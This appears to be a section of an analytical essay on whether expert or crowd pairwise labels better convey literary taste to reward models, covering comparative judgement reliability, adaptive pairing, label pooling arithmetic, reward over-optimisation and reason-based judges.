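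No AI laboratory appears to have published a controlled comparison of models trained on expert labels and on crowd labels for prose. In such an experiment, professional writers and crowdworkers could label the same pairs of responses under the same conditions, and two copies of the same model would each train on one group's labels. New panels of writers and general readers would then compare the two copies' work without knowing which copy produced it. A laboratory would have to run the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of labels to test whether the experts' judgements are more useful, and once with equal budgets to test whether they are worth the price.

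The closest published studies each lack part of this design. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a second reward model on crowdworkers' edits to compare with LAMP's. OpenAI compared two groups of labellers for InstructGPT but chose neither for literary skill. Laboratories may have run better tests in private, and their spending on writers might reflect good results. But a few dozen writers cost little compared with training a large model, so laboratories might consider them worth trying even without evidence.

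## How much of an expert's taste pairwise comparisons can carry

For experts and crowdworkers alike, much of the work is reading two responses and marking the better one. A novelist and a crowdworker therefore produce the same kind of label. The novelist may have noticed unconvincing dialogue or thought of an ending that neither response reached, but the label records only the choice of A or B.

### Why examiners compare essays

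Skilled readers can often tell at once which of two paragraphs is better but struggle to explain why. In a comparison, they only have to give the verdict, so the method suits qualities that nobody can define well. Education researchers have been testing this idea on pupils' work since the 1990s.

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement in 1927. He assumed that the impression an object makes on a person varies a little from one occasion to the next. The weaker of two essays therefore sometimes wins, and wins more often the closer the two are in quality, so the share of wins shows how far apart they are. The Bradley–Terry model builds on the same idea. The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt later brought comparisons into exam marking. *Comparative judgement in education research* gives the example of an English teacher who sees two pieces of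 writing and decides which is better.

Pairwise comparisons also remove the effect of a judge's leniency or severity, which affects the marks they give but not which of two works they pick as better (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012, *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*). Two of LAMP's writers could have agreed about every pair even though their median scores were five points apart.

Comparisons can be quick, too. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, timed five people judging paintings. They took 10.7 seconds per item to compare and 27.3 seconds to score. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a test of two LLM judges on six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies and at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. By the Spearman–Brown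 formula, separate scoring would need about seven verdicts per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8, while comparing would need fewer than two. Accuracy improved less, with comparisons matching the majority of human rankings 73% of the time and separate scores 63–69%.

### How many comparisons an essay needs

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. The usual measure of reliability estimates how much of the spread in the scores reflects real differences:

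reliability = (variance of scores − average squared error) / variance of scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.64, the reliability is 0.84. The median reliability across the 101 sets was 0.91. A stricter check splits the judges into two random groups and correlates their scores. The median correlation was 0.79, which is lower partly because each group supplies only half of the comparisons.

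Kinnear and his co-authors recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are essays. Each comparison involves two essays, so each essay appears about 20 times. They also advise aiming for a reliability of 0.8 on the usual measure instead of the customary 0.7. An earlier analysis of 49 education datasets suggested 26 to 37 appearances per essay for a reliability of 0.9.

Pairwise comparison takes a lot of reading time when the texts are long. Suppose a developer wants scores for 100 stories that take six minutes each to read. A thousand comparisons would require 2,000 readings, or 200 hours, if the judges read both stories every time. Three separate ratings per story would take 30 hours. Training a reward model reduces the problem because the model combines evidence from many texts and doesn't require a firm score for each one. But developers often collect just one label per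 pair, so they have little evidence about any particular text.

High reliability means that a similar group of judges would probably produce similar scores. Some researchers reportedly go further and treat the method as inherently valid because it draws on the collective view of experts. According to a reply from Loughborough University, Kelly and colleagues criticised that argument in 2022. The argument has the same weakness as the argument from agreement in the Consensual Assessment Technique, since experts can share a convention as well as a skill.

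### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Some systems use earlier results to choose each new pair, so that essays that seem similar in quality are compared more often. Pollitt argued that this adaptive pairing makes the method more efficient. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can also produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

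This can happen when winners are paired with winners. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared with other lucky essays. Even if it wins only half of those later comparisons, it keeps its high score because its opponents have high scores too. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts the spread as a real difference in quality.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation in real marking, using 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. According to *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024), all the judges were English examiners, and 18 of them made the adaptive comparisons. These comparisons gave a reliability of 0.97. To estimate the inflation, the researchers then had examiners compare every possible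 pair among 20 of the essays. Their final analysis corrected the figure to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. However, the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

The argument continues in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), which sets Pollitt's claims against Bramley's warning. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reassures users, but RM Compare is itself an adaptive product. *Reliability*, from No More Marking, another comparison platform, calls the usual statistic "contentious and arguably opaque" and recommends also reporting the correlation between two independent groups of judges.

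The evidence favours Bramley on the statistic itself. In Kinnear and colleagues' data, adaptive sessions averaged 0.92, while non-adaptive sessions in the same range of comparisons per item averaged 0.85. It is less clear whether adaptive pairing still saves enough work to be worthwhile. AI developers face a similar risk if they use a reward model's current scores to choose which pairs to label next. A second, independent group of raters would give them a fairer check.

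### What a single choice leaves out

A choice between two texts carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It usually carries less because raters make mistakes. If either text is equally likely to be the better one and a rater picks it with probability p, then:

information in bits = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

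An expert who is right 75% of the time supplies 0.19 bits per label, about six times as much as the 0.03 bits from a crowdworker who is right 60% of the time. Even an infallible expert could supply no more than one bit per label. Ranking several texts at once can supply more, and each nine-way ranking collected for InstructGPT holds up to 18.5 bits. This is less than the 36 bits that 36 separate pairs could hold, because many of the pairs in a ranking follow from the others.

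The label also doesn't record which feature decided the choice. Suppose an editor prefers a version that is shorter, uses plainer words and leaves a character's grief unstated. The label fits a preference for any of these. A reward model can separate them only if it is trained on pairs in which, for example, the longer version is the more restrained. If brevity and restraint nearly always occur together, the model may learn to reward brevity because length is easier to detect. LitBench balanced the lengths of winning and losing stories for a similar reason.

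A rater who dislikes both texts also has no way to say so. One of them still becomes the preferred text, and the reward model learns to score it above the other. A tie option would not solve this, since two texts can be equally good or equally bad. A separate button for "neither is acceptable" would record the rejection and take one more click. Comparisons also have trouble at the ends of the scale. In the randomly paired GCSE study, eight essays won or lost every comparison. The basic Bradley–Terry formula has no finite score for such an essay, because a more extreme score always fits the results better.

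A reward model also can't learn about a quality from comparisons between texts that both lack it. If a model writes a story with real subtext once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 10,000 pairs will contain about two such stories. The writers who know most about subtext will spend nearly all their time choosing between stories that have none. Further training can make the rare stories more common once the reward model can recognise them, but two examples are unlikely to be enough for it to learn how.

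### When the choice is too easy

A choice that everyone would make carries almost no information, even when experts make it. A dataset can easily fill up with such choices, as a pilot for a benchmark called TasteBench shows. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues at the company Chance AI, 2026) reports that three experts judged 250 pairs of images, brand designs, book items and technical items, and were unanimous on 247. Five AI models agreed with the experts on every pair outside the visual category and on 84% to 91% of the pairs within it.

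The paper attributes the perfect scores to easy pairs. It advises researchers to treat a category in which every model scores 100% as unmeasured rather than solved. The preferred item also came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored just as high. Another program scored 91.2% by looking for a telltale word in the filenames. Wu and colleagues shuffled the order before testing the models, so position cannot explain the perfect scores.

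This is a small test by a company, and outsiders can't yet fully check the results because the preprint did not include the models' individual answers. The test's most useful lesson is about the benchmark's rule excluding any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agree. In a larger panel, this rule would also remove the close decisions on which experts' tastes differ, though many developers would see it as quality control.

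### Pooling experts with everyone else

A developer with a few expert labels and many crowd labels may simply combine them. In an invented example, MFA-trained readers choose an AI text over a human one 30% of the time, and general readers choose it 60% of the time. A developer mixes labels from both groups, and trained readers supply a share q of them. The AI text's share of wins in the mixture is:

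AI share = 0.3q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.3q

If the Bradley–Terry model has one score for the AI text and one for the human text, the best fit reproduces this share. The AI text gets the higher score whenever its share is above 0.5. The balance tips where:

0.6 − 0.3q = 0.5, so q = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3

The single score therefore matches the trained readers' preference only if they supply more than a third of the labels. The gap in the last column of this table is the log odds that the AI text wins.

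| Labels from trained readers | AI text's share of wins | AI score minus human score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 33% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

The threshold is below half because the trained readers' preference is stronger. Their choices are 20 points from an even split, compared with 10 for the general readers. But if experts earn seven times as much and everyone works at the same speed, experts who supply a third of the labels would account for about 78% of the wage bill. Just above the threshold, the developer would also get little for the money, since the reward model would give nearly equal scores to texts that both groups could tell apart.

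Training a separate reward model for each group avoids the problem if each group supplies enough labels, which very small groups may not. Bethi and colleagues found that one person's taste in paintings was much harder to predict than the average taste of five people, and suspect that noisy ratings and too little data for each person were the cause.

The developer could instead give expert labels more weight. If experts supply 5% of the labels, each expert label would have to count nine and a half times for the combined score to reach the threshold. The extra weight also multiplies the effect of any expert mistake.

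A third option is to give the reward model each rater's group as an input. The model can then learn from all the raters where the groups agree, such as on garbled sentences, and adjust its score by group where they differ. The developer still has to choose which group's score to use when training the language model.

### Experts who disagree with one another

Pooling can go wrong even when every label comes from an expert. Three equally large schools of editors might favour spare, ornate and comic prose respectively. Each school likes its own style best, finds a plain, competent text acceptable, and dislikes the other two styles equally. The plain text then beats a text in any of the three styles in two-thirds of comparisons, because only that style's own supporters vote against it. The spare, ornate and comic texts each win half their comparisons with one another.

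The Bradley–Terry formula gives the plain text a score about 0.69 higher than the others. A language model trained on that score will move towards plain prose, although no editor likes the plain text best. The editors love their favourites and only tolerate the plain text, but the labels don't record this, so a strong preference counts no more than a mild one.

More comparisons would only make the plain text's lead more certain. Disagreement can also leave scores unreliable even after many comparisons. In three of the datasets that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared more than 100 times. The researchers suggest this may be because people are known to differ in their tastes in food. Each taster made only three to five comparisons, so there was also little information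 about any one person's preferences.

### Training hard against a learned score

Training a language model hard to raise a reward score can eventually make its writing worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Even a small error in the reward model can cause this.

A test on fixed pairs can miss an error in a reward model that training then amplifies. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies a text's odds by exp(reward / β), where a smaller β allows more drift. In an invented example, a reward model gives 2 points too many to stories that end with a one-line paragraph, the starting model writes such an ending once in 1,000 stories, and all stories would otherwise score equally. The trained model will use the ending in 0.7% of stories when β is 1, in 5% when β is 0.5 and in 96% when β is 0.2. A test with 1,000 pairs of stories from the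 starting model would contain about two of these endings, so the error would hardly affect the reward model's accuracy.

Recent work on creative writing has run into such errors. *UniCreative* describes training with a judge that compares a model's responses and adds 2 points for a win or subtracts 2 for a loss. The researchers found that models trained this way tended to make long stories too short and short pieces too wordy. They added penalties of up to 5 points for the wrong length, so a length rule could outweigh the judge's assessment of the writing. The paper also argues that comparisons reduce the tendency to reward wordiness, but here they evidently did not reduce it enough. Raychev and colleagues' story writer, with its repeated opening line, is another recent example.

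Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained two judges that wrote reasons before giving a verdict, and compared those reasons with people's. One judge was trained to match human choices, and the other to match both the choices and the reasons. During training, the two matched the choices about equally often, but the choice-only judge's reasons became worse. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62%. A judge that relies on such shortcuts can do well in an accuracy test and still be easy to exploit.

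### Reasons and checklists

To obtain human reasons, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences with written explanations. It covers general conversation, code, science and several languages. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points. A judge then earned a reward according to this rule:

total reward = reward for matching reasons × reward for the right choice

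The reward for the choice is 1 or 0, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. The reward for reasons is higher if the judge recovers more of the points humans made and lists them early. Both rewards are necessary. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

One example concerns advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. According to the human checklist, one response omits the app's name and exceeds the limit. The human expert chose the other response, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. A pairwise comparison would record the same verdict for both models, even though o3 found three of the four human reasons, while o3-mini found none and praised the emoji and layout.

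The researchers used each kind of judge to train a language model and tested the results on the creative writing prompts in Arena Hard, a benchmark in which language models grade responses. The model scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the judge that had learned only from choices, and 69.1% after training with the judge that had also learned from reasons. The rest of the training was the same, so this is good evidence that adding reasons to choices helps.

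This result is weaker evidence that the explanations add taste. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to requirements in the prompts that a careful reader can check, such as word limits and elements that a story must include. When splitting the explanations, they also removed generic subjective statements, which might exclude a remark such as "the rhythm feels dead". For a separate set of human reasons about creative writing, they discarded examples on which three annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350.

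On that set, the judge trained on reasons recovered 25.3% of the human points, compared with 23.9% before training and 16.8% for the choice-only judge. So the reasons from other subjects mostly prevented a decline and taught the judge little about how people explain their literary preferences. Reasons from novelists might teach it more, but the paper includes no test of this.

How much extra work explanations require depends on what the developer already collects. Wang and colleagues say that turning an explanation into a checklist adds little work if annotators are writing explanations anyway, and that having to explain a choice encourages them to read more carefully. But writing an explanation is slower than a single click, and the researchers list their dependence on high-quality human annotation as a limit on scaling the method. Models can't yet reliably supply the explanations instead,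 since the best of the 19 they tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

### Rubrics, edits and finished works

Developers can reuse a rubric on thousands of texts at little cost, while an explanation applies to only one pair. A rubric also judges parts of a text separately, so a developer can see whether a story failed on its ending or its dialogue. Both texts in a pair can fail, and the rubric can include qualities that neither has. But it includes only what its writers managed to put into words, and someone still has to apply it. The language models tested in *Art or Artifice?* did this badly.

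*UniCreative* uses a judge that writes new criteria for every prompt. These might be atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The largest version matched LitBench's labels on 80.7% of pairs, up from 68.8% before training, but training on the labels could explain most of that improvement. LitBench's own reward models reached 78% without such criteria, only slightly less. The paper describes the judge as closely aligned with expert evaluations, but about 43,000 of its 49,000 training examples came from LitBench, whose labels are Reddit upvotes. The evidence for criteria stated by experts is also mixed, as *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* showed.

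Editing a text takes longer than choosing between two, but it also produces a better version. LAMP did not settle whether edits make better training data than choices.

A model can learn qualities from finished works that never appear in its own drafts. Developers can fine-tune a model on books, or derive scoring criteria from expert writing, as in *Aligning Autoresearch*. The author has already done the writing, so developers mainly need to find suitable works and get permission to use them. But a finished book only shows how one author handled a scene, and an editor would still have to explain why the model's version doesn't work.
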